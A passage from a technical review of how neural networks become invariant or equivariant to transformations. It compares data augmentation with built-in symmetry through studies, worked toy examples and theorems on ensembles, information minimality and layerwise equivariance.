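Gruver and colleagues also tested whether pretraining can replace built-in rotation symmetry. They took a vision transformer that had learned to fill in missing parts of images and trained it further on MNIST digits rotated by random angles. Its error rate was 1.14 per cent, lower than that of four of the six networks with built-in rotation symmetry, whose error rates ranged from 0.68 to 2.28 per cent. The best of the six made about 40 per cent fewer errors than the transformer.

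### Augmentation, width and convolution inside the network

Networks with similar outputs can differ in their intermediate layers. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, measured equivariance at every depth. They compared each channel's map for a transformed image with every channel's map for the original image, after applying the same transformation to the original image's maps, and kept the highest correlation. This lets a detector for horizontal edges match a detector for vertical edges after a quarter turn.

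In tests of four kinds of augmentation on ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR10, random crops and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes, made the middle and later layers more equivariant to shifts. Flips and CutMix had no clear benefit, and CutMix reduced equivariance in the middle layers. CutMix was part of the method that reduced the output error in Gruver and colleagues' example, so an augmentation that helps at the output may not help inside the network.

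The effect of size also depends on which layer is measured. When Bruintjes and colleagues made a network two, four or eight times as wide, its intermediate layers became less equivariant to shifts, but its final layer stayed about as invariant. They suggest that equivariant features help a narrow network represent images more efficiently, as it has to. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) also reports that larger vision and speech models often score worse on its equivariance measures. So the trend with size that Gruver and colleagues found doesn't hold for every measure.

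Bruintjes and colleagues then compared six ImageNet models. The four convolutional networks were more equivariant to shifts and rotations in their early and middle layers than the two patch-based models, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer. But the vision transformer was the most invariant to rotation at the output, and the two convolutional networks with the most rotation equivariance in earlier layers were the least invariant there. This suggests that convolution affects how networks reach an invariant output, though the evidence is weak because there were only six models and they also differed in size and training.

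Adding rotations to the training data had little effect on how equivariant a small convolutional network's early and middle layers were to rotation. Bruintjes and colleagues trained the network on six of the MNIST digits in three ways: upright, randomly rotated by quarter turns, and rotated with the orientation included in the label. Equivariance differed only in the last part of the network. Upright digits contain strokes in many directions, which may already be enough for early layers to learn rotated copies of the same detector.

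### Convolution-like filters without convolution

The small convolutional network above was built with filters that were local and shared between positions. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, asked whether a network could learn these properties instead. They used a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 100 units, each with its own weight for every pixel of a 28 × 28 image.

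The task was to tell images of small, random light and dark patches from images with patches about twice as wide. To make each image, Ingrosso and Goldt drew smoothly varying random values from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and passed each value through a function that levels off at both ends. Increasing a setting called the gain pushed most pixels towards one of two extremes, which gave the patches sharp edges. The statistics were the same at every position, so the data had the shift symmetry that a convolution assumes.

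The network classified more than 98 per cent of the images correctly. About half of the hidden units developed local filters, with large weights in one small region and weights near zero elsewhere. The other half developed wave-like patterns across the whole image. In further experiments, the local filters had similar shapes and together covered the whole input, so the network had learned an approximate form of weight sharing. These filters also resembled those that a convolutional network learned on the same task.

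Ingrosso and Goldt measured how local a filter is by dividing the sum of the fourth powers of its weights by the square of the sum of their squares. A filter with weights (1,0,0,0) gives 1, while one with weights (1,1,1,1) gives 4/16 = 0.25. This ratio rose during training for the local filters and stayed small for the others.

They then trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariance, so the average product of any two pixel values did not change. These images looked blurred. The network was only slightly less accurate, but it learned no local filters. Both datasets had shift symmetry, so shift symmetry alone does not produce local filters.

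The fourth-order cumulant was the statistic that mattered. It is the average product of four pixel values minus the part predicted by the average products of pairs, and it is zero for Gaussian data. For example, suppose all four values are the same pixel x, which has an average of 0 and an average square of 1. The pairs then predict an average x⁴ of 3, which is what Gaussian values give. If x is always +1 or −1, the average x⁴ is 1, so the cumulant is 1 − 3 = −2. The covariance can't distinguish the two cases because it is the same in both.

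In a simplified model with one hidden unit, the filter became more local as the gain increased. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed the fourth-order cumulant from the equation for the unit's training, the filter did not become local at any gain. The filters became local partly because training tends to favour filters whose output is far from Gaussian. A sum over many distant pixels is nearly Gaussian whatever the individual pixels look like, while a sum over a few neighbours keeps more of their two-valued character.

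The experiment shows that data can produce a convolution-like structure under favourable conditions. One version of the task used 40 million images of only 20 × 20 pixels. Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks do not develop this structure when they learn to classify ordinary photographs, unless researchers add techniques such as removing weights during training.

### Does built-in symmetry still help at scale?

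If a network can learn a symmetry from enough data, building it in might become pointless as training sets and computing power grow. Some prominent recent models of protein structure have replaced built-in rotation symmetry with augmentation. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one on simulated solid objects that fall and collide. Both had to predict where the objects would be a moment later. Rotating or moving the whole scene should rotate or move the prediction in the same way, and the equivariant transformer was designed to ensure this.

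Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For an amount of compute C, the best achievable errors followed two power laws:

ordinary transformer: error = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant transformer: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant transformer's error was about half the ordinary transformer's. Their scaling exponents agreed within the uncertainty, so the advantage did not clearly grow or shrink with compute. According to the first formula, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its error. But the operation count is idealized, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. Slower software for the equivariant design could therefore cancel most of its advantage.

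With less training data and the same compute, the gap between the two transformers widened. Augmentation then made the ordinary transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one, if it trained for thousands of epochs. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer kept its lead.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) found an advantage that grows with compute. The networks predicted the energy of a molecule, which is invariant to rotation, and the forces on its atoms, which rotate with it. The last column below is calculated from each exponent.

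| Network | Geometric information it uses | Compute exponent | Cut in error from 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Relative positions, no symmetry built in | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

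The gap also widened when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations, which answers the objection about slow software. Adding five rotated copies of each molecule to the ordinary network's training data did not improve its compute exponent. In a separate test of 100 epochs on 1 per cent of the data, augmentation prevented overfitting but only brought the exponent back to about 0.14, its value on fresh data.

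Symmetry may not be the main reason for the larger exponents. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotation symmetry built in, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. EGNN's exponent is only 0.031 higher than the ordinary network's. Much of the benefit could therefore come from the richer geometric information that the later designs use. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that rotations have only three degrees of freedom, far fewer than a molecule's atomic positions, so removing rotations would not obviously explain such a large effect.

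The choice of data can also change such comparisons. Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, trained three models of atomic forces on between 10,000 and 1.16 million material structures. They selected the smaller training sets in ten ways, and within each architecture, the scaling exponent for training-set size varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2 with the selection method. MACE, an equivariant model, usually beat M3GNet, which uses only invariant quantities, but it did worse with 10,000 structures selected to balance combinations of elements or chemical formulas. Both models have built-in symmetry, so this result concerns which kind to build in, but it still casts doubt on the common assumption that equivariant designs always have an advantage when data are scarce.

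### What still divides the two answers

Both approaches require a symmetry that suits the task. Building full rotation invariance into a digit classifier would make it hard to tell 6 from 9, and training a network on labelled upright digits would do little to teach it that invariance. The two approaches also depend on each other. Convolutional networks need training to become invariant to shifts, and what a network learns from data depends on its architecture. Petrini and colleagues showed this dependence on architecture through contrasting results for convolutional and fully connected networks.

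Only building an invariance into the architecture can guarantee it for every input, and only if aliasing or other details don't break it. In *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025), networks had to outline objects that changed size independently of one another. Augmenting the training data with such changes made the networks more consistent, but not reliably so. Gruver and colleagues consider built-in symmetry most valuable where it has to be exact, as with the rotation of molecules. Many variations in photographs follow no exact rule that a designer could build in, so networks have to learn to handle them from examples.

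The main open disagreement is over whether the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. Brehmer and colleagues found that it stays roughly constant, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that it grows, but the two groups studied different tasks and architectures. Brehmer and colleagues' largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time required, and they make no claims beyond that range.

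## What in training pushes a network towards invariance?

Variation in the data can make a network invariant only through its effect on the loss, the measure of error that training lowers. An ordinary loss has no term for invariance, and theorists have offered two kinds of explanation for why invariance appears anyway. In explanations based on symmetry, training data that look the same after a transformation give the loss a matching symmetry, so gradient descent does not favour one version of an input over another. In explanations based on information, noise and limited capacity restrict how much a network can pass from layer to layer, so a network that still does its task has to drop details the task doesn't need.

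### Two weights and a mirror image

The smallest useful case is a model with two weights that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for a two-pixel image (x₁, x₂). A mirror flip swaps the pixels, so the model is invariant to it exactly when w₁ = w₂. If the weights start at (0,0) and the only training example is the image (1,0) with target 1, the squared error is (w₁ − 1)², which doesn't depend on w₂. Gradient descent therefore raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0, so the trained model outputs 1 for (1,0) but 0 for its mirror image (0,1).

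Augmentation adds the image (0,1), also with target 1. The loss becomes (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)², and swapping the two weights doesn't change it. Its only minimum is (1,1), so training ends there. The model now outputs x₁ + x₂ and is invariant for every image, including images outside the training set, such as (5,2).

A symmetric loss does not always push a network towards invariance. Suppose the only training image is (1,1), with target 2. The image is its own mirror image, so augmentation adds nothing. The loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is symmetric, but any two weights that add up to 2 minimize it. Each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so any initial difference between them remains.

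| Initial weights | Final weights | Output for (1,0) | Output for (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.2) | (1.2, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| (0.2, 0.6) | (0.8, 1.2) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| *Average of the last two models* | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The symmetry guarantees only that the mirrored version of any solution is also a solution. Whether a given model becomes invariant depends on its initial weights and the shape of the loss.

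### What holds for deep linear networks

*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) compares three ways to make a network invariant: building the invariance in, augmenting the data, and adding a penalty to the loss. The networks it studies have several layers but no nonlinear functions, so each network multiplies its input by a single matrix W. A narrow layer limits the rank of W, which is the number of independent combinations of pixels that the output can depend on. This limit makes the problem harder than ordinary linear regression, because the average of two low-rank matrices can have a rank too high for the network to represent.

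To compare the methods in the two-weight model, suppose the targets are slightly inconsistent, with 1 for (1,0) and 0.6 for (0,1). Building the symmetry in forces the weights to be equal, and the best common value is 0.8. Augmentation adds (0,1) with target 1 and (1,0) with target 0.6, so each weight has to fit both targets, and its best value is again 0.8. The penalty method keeps the original two examples and adds λ(w₁ − w₂)² to the loss. The best weights then average 0.8 and differ by 0.4/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 2 they are 0.84 and 0.76, and they become equal only as λ goes to infinity.

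Duan and Montúfar prove that the same pattern holds for networks with a rank limit. With full augmentation, the best solution is the same as with built-in symmetry. The best solution under a penalty moves continuously towards that solution as the penalty grows. The proof assumes squared error, training images varied enough to span the whole input space, and a finite group formed by repeating a single transformation, such as a quarter turn.

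They also count the critical points, the matrices W at which the slope of the loss is zero and training might slow down or stop. For example, a network with one hidden unit and four outputs might need to give the same output when a row of four pixels is mirrored. An invariant W can then use only the sum of the outer pixels and the sum of the inner ones. There are typically two critical points with built-in symmetry, the same two with augmentation, and four with the penalty. In all three methods, only the best solution is a minimum. The others are saddles, where the loss still decreases in some direction, so the network can't get trapped in a worse minimum.

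Duan and Montúfar trained two-layer linear networks to ignore quarter turns, using 1,000 handwritten digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. They left out the nines because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. All three methods (augmentation, a penalty and built-in symmetry) levelled off after around 500 epochs, and they reached similar accuracy when the penalty was well chosen. Augmentation took the most computation because it needed four times as many images and about four times as many weights as built-in symmetry. The non-invariant part of W first grew and then shrank towards zero under augmentation, but it never disappeared under the penalty.

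The proof depends on linearity. A linear function that treats enough images correctly must also treat every weighted sum of them correctly, so invariance on the training set extends to all inputs. This isn't guaranteed for nonlinear networks. Duan and Montúfar found that augmentation and built-in symmetry still reached similar losses in small nonlinear networks, but that more expressive models had more trouble learning the invariance from data. They also cite experiments by Moskalev and colleagues (2023) in which shallow ReLU classifiers trained on varied data did not acquire the genuine invariance that weight tying provides.

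### Staying symmetric and drifting away

In the table above, the model that started at (0,0) kept equal weights throughout training. *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) proves that the same can happen in nonlinear networks. If a network's layers all start out equivariant and it trains on fully augmented data, the layers stay equivariant, because averaging the gradient over all transformed copies of the data cancels the part that would break the symmetry.

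This requires that every transformation be equally common in the data, that the activation functions be equivariant too, and that each step of gradient descent use all the data, because the proof doesn't cover training on random batches. The architecture must also be compatible with the symmetry. Nordenfors and colleagues show that their main condition fails for a convolutional filter with a lopsided shape, which, unlike one shaped like a cross, looks different after a quarter turn. Finally, the weights must be expressed in a way that doesn't stretch some directions more than others.

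Ordinary training starts from random weights, which are almost never exactly symmetric, so it matters whether small asymmetries shrink or grow. Nordenfors and colleagues show that near a symmetric solution, this depends on the curvature of the augmented loss. An asymmetry dies out if the loss rises in every asymmetric direction, as (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)² does, and grows if the loss falls in one of them.

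The second case can occur even in a tiny model. Suppose the output is (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² and the task is exclusive or, with target 1 for (1,0) and (0,1) and target 0 for (1,1). These data are symmetric under the mirror flip. Training from equal positive weights leads to (1/3, 1/3), where the loss is about 1.78, the lowest possible with equal weights. But raising one weight slightly and lowering the other reduces the loss further. A model with unequal initial weights therefore ends at (1, −1) or (−1, 1), where the loss is zero.

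Nordenfors and colleagues prove the general version of this difference. Augmentation and built-in symmetry have the same symmetric resting points. Any that are stable with augmentation are also stable with built-in symmetry, but some are stable only with built-in symmetry. A model that leaves the symmetric weights can still be invariant, though. At weights (1, −1), the model computes (x₁ − x₂)², which a mirror flip doesn't change.

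To test the theory, Nordenfors and colleagues trained 90 small convolutional networks with built-in rotation symmetry on MNIST, then removed the constraint and continued training with augmentation. The networks that met the conditions on the architecture and the weights stayed close to the symmetric weights, while the others drifted away. The experiment provides little evidence about how a network with random initial weights would reach symmetric weights.

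### Why an ensemble can be invariant when its members are not

In the last row of the earlier table, averaging two non-invariant models gives an invariant one. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves a much more general version of this. An ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random initial weights, and its prediction is the average of theirs. The paper shows that if the networks are infinitely wide and train on fully augmented data, the ensemble is equivariant at every moment of training and for every input, even one unlike anything in the training set.

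Very wide networks are easier to analyse because their training follows a fixed kernel, K(x, x′), which measures how much a training step on image x′ changes the output for image x. The average prediction for x is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the kernel determines the weights. For a fully connected network and a label that rotation doesn't affect, the argument has three steps:

1. Random initial weights give no pixel a special role, so rotating both images leaves the kernel unchanged: K(gx, gx′) = K(x, x′).
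2. Rotating only the test image therefore has the same effect on the kernel as rotating every training image the other way.
3. With full augmentation, rotating every training image only reorders the training set, and each rotated image has the same label as before. The sum contains the same terms in a different order, so the prediction doesn't change.

The theorem assumes a finite group, squared error and an average over all possible initial weights, in addition to infinite width and full augmentation. Real ensembles have a limited number of members, so their average deviates from the ideal one. Under Gerken and Kessel's bound, halving the permitted deviation requires four times as many members.

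They tested the theorem on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets whose energy doesn't change when the grid turns by 90 degrees. On random inputs very different from the training data, single networks deviated from invariance by 82 per cent of a typical energy, but large ensembles of wide networks deviated by only about 0.8 per cent. The largest ensembles had 10,000 members. If the members' deviations are independent, averaging that many should shrink the deviation by a factor of about 100, so the improvement is roughly what averaging alone would produce.

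In another test, they trained convolutional networks on rotated pictures of clothing and then showed the networks handwritten digits. The table gives the average number of rotated versions of a digit, including the upright one, that the networks labelled the same as the upright version.

| | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, single network | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
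| Augmentation, ensemble of 100 | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
| Built-in rotation symmetry | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |

Built-in symmetry is exact only for quarter turns, because for any other rotation the software has to estimate values between pixels. In a third test, on microscope images of colorectal tissue, an ensemble of just five networks was more invariant than its members.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) shows that infinite width is unnecessary. Its proof generalizes the pair of models in the earlier table. Every set of initial weights has a transformed twin, just as (0.2, 0.6) is the mirrored twin of (0.6, 0.2). If both twins are equally likely initially, they remain equally likely after any amount of training on symmetric data, and the asymmetries in their outputs cancel in the average. The proof covers networks of any size, stochastic gradient descent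 (which uses a small random batch of examples at each step), random instead of full augmentation, and continuous groups such as all rotations. It still requires an architecture compatible with the symmetry.

The paper tests this last condition with ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks, trained on digits with random quarter turns. With symmetrically shaped filters, an average of 3.89 of the four rotations of a greyscale photograph got the same label, even though the networks had never seen such photographs. With lopsided filters and ordinary random initial weights, the average was 3.66. The difference is in the expected direction, but the theory doesn't fully explain why the lopsided version came so close to 4.

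These theorems prove that symmetric training preserves the ideal ensemble's equivariance while the ensemble learns the task. The ensemble is already equivariant before training, because the average output of infinitely wide networks is then zero for every input. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* also reports that ensembles with asymmetric initial weights became more invariant during training. This suggests that training does push ensembles towards invariance, but the paper leaves the explanation open. The theorems also don't explain how a single network such as InceptionV1 becomes invariant, because they allow each member of the ensemble to be far from invariant.

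### Minimal information and invariance

Symmetry arguments apply only to transformations that form a group, and many nuisances, such as clutter in front of an object, do not form one. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) proposes an explanation that applies to any nuisance. It uses mutual information, I(a; b), which is the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b and is zero if the two are independent.

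Let x be the input, y the label and z the network's representation of x. A nuisance n is anything that affects x but is independent of y. The representation is sufficient if it contains as much information about the label as the input does, so that I(z; y) = I(x; y). It is minimal if, among all sufficient representations, it retains the least information about the input, I(z; x). Achille and Soatto call a representation invariant to n if I(z; n) = 0. Their central claim is that, when the input determines the label, a sufficient representation is invariant to nuisances if and only if it is minimal.

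For example, suppose a picture shows either a dog or a cat, lit from one of four corners, with all eight combinations equally likely. If nothing else varies, the picture contains three bits of information, one for the animal and two for the lighting.

| What the representation keeps | Information about the picture | Information about the lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and exact corner | 3 bits | 2 bits |
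| Animal and side (left or right) | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Animal only | 1 bit | 0 bits |

All three representations are sufficient. In each, the information about the lighting equals the total information minus the one bit the task needs, so reducing the total to its minimum removes all information about the lighting.

The general inequality follows in four steps:

1. The representation is computed from the input alone, so it can't reveal more about the label and the nuisance together than it does about the input: I(z; y, n) ≤ I(z; x).
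2. The information about both splits into two parts: I(z; y, n) = I(z; n) + I(z; y | n), where the last term is what z reveals about the label to someone who already knows the nuisance.
3. The label and the nuisance are independent, so knowing the nuisance can't make z less informative about the label: I(z; y | n) ≥ I(z; y).
4. The representation is sufficient, so I(z; y) = I(x; y).

Together these give

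I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

The right-hand side is the information that the representation retains beyond what the task needs. If this excess is zero, the representation contains no information about any nuisance. For the converse, Achille and Soatto prove that one can always define a single nuisance that, together with the label, determines the input. If the input also determines the label, the two sides are equal for this nuisance, so any excess is information about it.

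The equivalence therefore concerns all nuisances at once. A network can be invariant to rotation and still be far from minimal because it retains the lighting and the background. The definition of invariance is also statistical, which makes it weaker in one respect than requiring f(gx) = f(x). If the objects in a collection of pictures already have completely random orientations, and each picture is turned by a further random angle, the turned picture carries no information about that angle. Even a representation that keeps the entire picture then counts as invariant to the further turn.

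### How noise could remove nuisances

A layer that gives every input a different output loses no information, even if it completely rearranges that information. With noise, it can lose information because similar outputs become indistinguishable. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 8. If noise blurs differences smaller than 1, the unit has about eight distinguishable levels, or three bits. If noise blurs differences smaller than 4, it has only two levels, or one bit. The unit can still use that bit to distinguish dogs from cats, but then it can't also encode the lighting.

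Other operations that restrict the flow between layers work in the same way, including pooling and dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. Achille and Soatto prove that if the final layer is still sufficient after several such steps, it is at least as insensitive to nuisances as the layers before it. The result assumes that each layer receives information only from the previous one. It doesn't imply that adding layers always helps, since a very deep network may be too hard to train to sufficiency.

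Most networks have no explicit limit on the information in their activations, so Achille and Soatto study the information in the weights, meaning how much one could learn about the training set from the trained weights. The weights of a network that memorized every example would contain a lot of this information, while purely random weights would contain none. Achille and Soatto's model multiplies each weight by random noise, and stronger noise leaves less information in the weights.

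Achille and Soatto connect the two kinds of information for a single linear layer whose weights have noise of strength α. The layer's information about its input, plus a measure of how much its units duplicate one another, is at least −½ log(1 − e^(−α)) per unit. This is about 1.7 bits for α = 0.1 and 0.33 bits for α = 1. With many inputs, the actual value is close to this minimum, so noisier weights make the layer carry less information about each image. The proof assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the outputs have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. For several layers, they have only an upper bound, which may be far above the true value.

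The final step extends the argument to ordinary training, which adds no noise to the weights. Achille and Soatto cite evidence that stochastic gradient descent tends to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Such weights don't have to be stored precisely, so they can contain little information about the training set. If so, ordinary training would favour invariance even when it isn't designed to. This step is much less certain than the inequality, because it relies on the simplified model of noisy layers and on results about stochastic gradient descent that hold under certain conditions.

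In their main test of invariance, Achille and Soatto placed ten small squares at random positions on MNIST digits. They trained classifiers with different penalties on the information in the weights, then used a second network to estimate how much information about the squares each representation contained. Representations trained with stronger penalties contained less information about the squares, but the same amount about the digit. In a similar experiment with faces, they tried to recreate each photograph from its representation. With a strong penalty, the recreated face had the original expression and hair colour but a different background and hairstyle.

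The estimates in the digit experiment aren't guaranteed to be accurate. More importantly, both experiments explicitly penalized the information in the weights. They support the claim that limiting this information increases invariance, but they can't show that ordinary training limits it enough to have that effect.

### Do trained networks actually discard nuisances?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported, from small-scale experiments, that training has two phases. The network quickly learns to predict the labels, then slowly compresses its activations, discarding information about the input. Achille and Soatto suggest that their theory could explain the second phase. But Saxe and colleagues (2018) disputed that training generally compresses activations.

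Part of the difficulty is that a network without noise has no natural limit on how finely its activations can vary. Researchers can round the activations to get a finite number of bits, but the apparent compression may then depend on the activation function. Suppose a unit receives the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, each input's label is its sign, and we round the unit's activations to the nearest tenth.

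| Activation function | Weight | Rounded activations | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.5 | −0.8, −0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 2 bits |
| tanh | 3 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 bit |
| ReLU | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 bits |
| ReLU | 3 | 0, 0, 3, 6 | 1.5 bits |

As its weight grows, the tanh unit seems to discard the input's size and keep only its sign, because tanh flattens out near −1 and 1. The ReLU unit shows no compression. Strictly speaking, the tanh unit hasn't lost any information either, because its four activations would still be different without rounding.

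The objection by Saxe and colleagues applies to the claim that networks normally compress during training, and therefore to the inference that ordinary training produces minimal representations. It does not affect the inequality, which holds whether or not any real network is minimal. It also does not affect networks with added noise or an explicit penalty, such as the digit classifiers above.

Hernández-García and colleagues (2019) raised a more direct problem when they found that the activations of trained networks were far from invariant to the transformations commonly used in augmentation. Achille and Soatto's own inequality implies that a sufficient representation can't be minimal if it still reveals how an image was rotated or shifted, so the finding is evidence that ordinary training leaves representations with much more information than the task needs. This fits with Bouchacourt and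 colleagues' result that random crops and flips barely increased invariance in the last layer before the output. It also fits with Petrini and colleagues' finding that their networks became more sensitive to pixel noise, which is irrelevant to the label, as the training set grew.

The same finding limits what the symmetry arguments can explain, but it doesn't contradict the theorems. Duan and Montúfar's result concerns the output of a linear network, Nordenfors and colleagues' result concerns networks that start with equivariant layers, and the ensemble theorems hold even when individual members lack the symmetry. The finding does count against the looser idea that training a network on transformed copies of images makes its hidden layers invariant to those transformations. The loss constrains only the output, which can be invariant even if the earlier layers aren't.

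## Must an invariant network have symmetric weights?

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, if a network's overall function respects a symmetry, as it does when the output is invariant, each of its layers does too. The hidden layers are then equivariant, and their activations change in a simple way when the input is transformed. In the most familiar cases, the units swap activations, some of which may also change sign.

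### Filters that mirror each other

A network with two hidden units receives a two-pixel image (x₁, x₂). The units compute tanh(2x₁ + x₂) and tanh(x₁ + 2x₂), and the network outputs their sum. Neither filter, (2,1) or (1,2), is symmetric, but each is the mirror image of the other. Flipping the image therefore swaps the two activations and leaves their sum unchanged.

According to the theorem, a tanh network can be invariant to flips only if each filter in its first layer is its own mirror image or has a mirrored partner, give or take a change of sign. The only exceptions are some degenerate cases.

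The main condition is that the network's weights are identifiable. Reordering the hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, never changes the function a network computes. With tanh, neither does reversing the sign of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u). The weights are identifiable if every other set of weights that computes the same function can be reached by these changes.

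The proof then takes four steps, shown here for a mirror flip:

1. Mirroring every first-layer filter has the same effect as mirroring the image. This gives a second set of weights.
2. The network is invariant, so both sets of weights compute the same function.
3. By identifiability, the second set is a reshuffled version of the first. In the example, the mirrored filters are (1,2) and (2,1), which are the original filters in reverse order.
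4. Mirroring the image therefore only reshuffles the first layer's activations. The middle layers have the same weights in both sets, so each must turn a reshuffling of its inputs into a reshuffling of its outputs. At the last layer, the reshuffling has no effect on the output.

If the filters were (2,1) and (1,3), their mirror images would be (1,2) and (3,1), which are not the original pair in a different order. The network therefore couldn't be invariant, and it would output about 1.73 for the image (1,0) and 1.76 for (0,1).

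For a larger group, such as all quarter turns, the reshufflings also have to combine correctly, so that applying the quarter-turn reshuffling twice gives the half-turn reshuffling. Identifiability ensures this because it requires each transformation to have only one reshuffling.

This is much stronger than equivariance in the wide sense. Any layer that gives every image a different set of activations is equivariant in that sense, because one could in principle recover the image from the activations, mirror it and run the layer again. We can't learn anything about the weights from equivariance of that kind, but we can tell from a reshuffling which units are partners.

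However, the theorem doesn't determine which reshuffling a network will use. A flip could swap units, as in the toy dog-head circuit, or leave each one unchanged, as in the jumble detector.

### Unused units and ReLU

Shahverdi and colleagues describe a case in which identifiability fails. Suppose the two hidden filters are (1,1) and (2,3), with output weights −2 and 0. The second unit has no effect on the output, so the network is invariant to flips even though (2,3) has no mirrored partner. Replacing (2,3) with (0,0) makes both layers equivariant without changing the function.

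Duplicate units also cause ambiguity, because two copies of a unit with output weights of 1 and 3 have the same effect as two copies with weights of 2 and 2. In such cases, the theorem applies to the smaller network left after removing the unused and duplicate units.

Earlier mathematical work had established identifiability, apart from these cases, for tanh and some other activation functions. Only partial results exist for deep ReLU networks. One obstacle is that ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, so two units with opposite filters can together pass on a weighted sum of their inputs with no nonlinearity applied. A network can split such a sum between its units in infinitely many ways.

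For example, four ReLU units with filters (3,1), (−3,−1), (−2,0) and (2,0) and output weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1 compute

(3x₁ + x₂) − 2x₁ = x₁ + x₂

The output is invariant to flips and every unit is in use, but no filter has a mirrored partner. A network with filters (1,1) and (−1,−1) and output weights of 1 and −1 computes the same function with symmetric weights. Both sets of weights have the same error, so a loss that measures only error doesn't favor the symmetric set.

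### Mirrored filters in trained networks

To illustrate the theorem, Shahverdi and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on CIFAR10 photographs, cropped and resized to 14 × 14 pixels. Some learned to classify the images and others to reproduce them. The first layer had 64 units, followed by either tanh or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

In the tanh networks, the first layer had symmetric filters, filters with a mirrored copy, and filters with a mirrored copy of opposite sign. These are the patterns the theorem predicts for tanh. In the GELU networks, especially the one that reproduced images, many filters instead had an unmirrored copy of opposite sign. GELU also satisfies the identity above, so these pairs can pass on plain weighted sums, which is useful for copying an image.

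Another network began with an attention layer of eight heads, each with its own weights that determined which parts of the image it drew information from. When the input was mirrored, most heads mirrored their attention patterns, but the first and fifth also swapped patterns with each other.

The training strongly encouraged this symmetry. It included mirrored images, and its second half added an equivariance loss, which penalizes outputs that don't respect the flip. Training this way is reasonable for illustrating a theorem about networks that are already symmetric, but it can't show that ordinary training would produce the same structure. The evidence is also limited to pictures of a few networks, without counts or measurements of how closely the partners matched.

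The theorem also does not cover skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They are common in modern networks, including ResNets and transformers. Identifiability is unproven for deep networks with ordinary attention.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the overall function is exactly symmetric. If the unused unit above had an output weight of 0.001 instead of 0, the output would be almost invariant, but the filter (2,3) would still be far from symmetric. InceptionV1's rotated and mirrored families resemble the structure in the theorem, but the theorem does not explain them, because that network uses ReLU and its symmetries are only approximate.

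### Addition as an invariance

Modular addition has an exact symmetry, and researchers have studied in detail the weights that networks learn for it. The task is to add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed modulus p. The answer stays the same if a rises by some amount and b falls by the same amount. With modulus 7, (2,3), (4,1) and (6,6) all give 5, the last because 12 leaves a remainder of 5. The seven pairs that give 5 form one orbit. A network that solves the task must be invariant within each orbit and distinguish between orbits.

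The network has a separate input for each number, so nothing in the input indicates that 3 lies between 2 and 4. It gives a score to every possible answer c and chooses the highest. One way to solve the task is to build the scores from waves of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where the whole number k is the wave's frequency. The wave depends only on a + b, so it has the required invariance. It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, because the cosine of a whole number of turns is 1. The table shows the scores for a + b = 5 with modulus 7.

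| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 |
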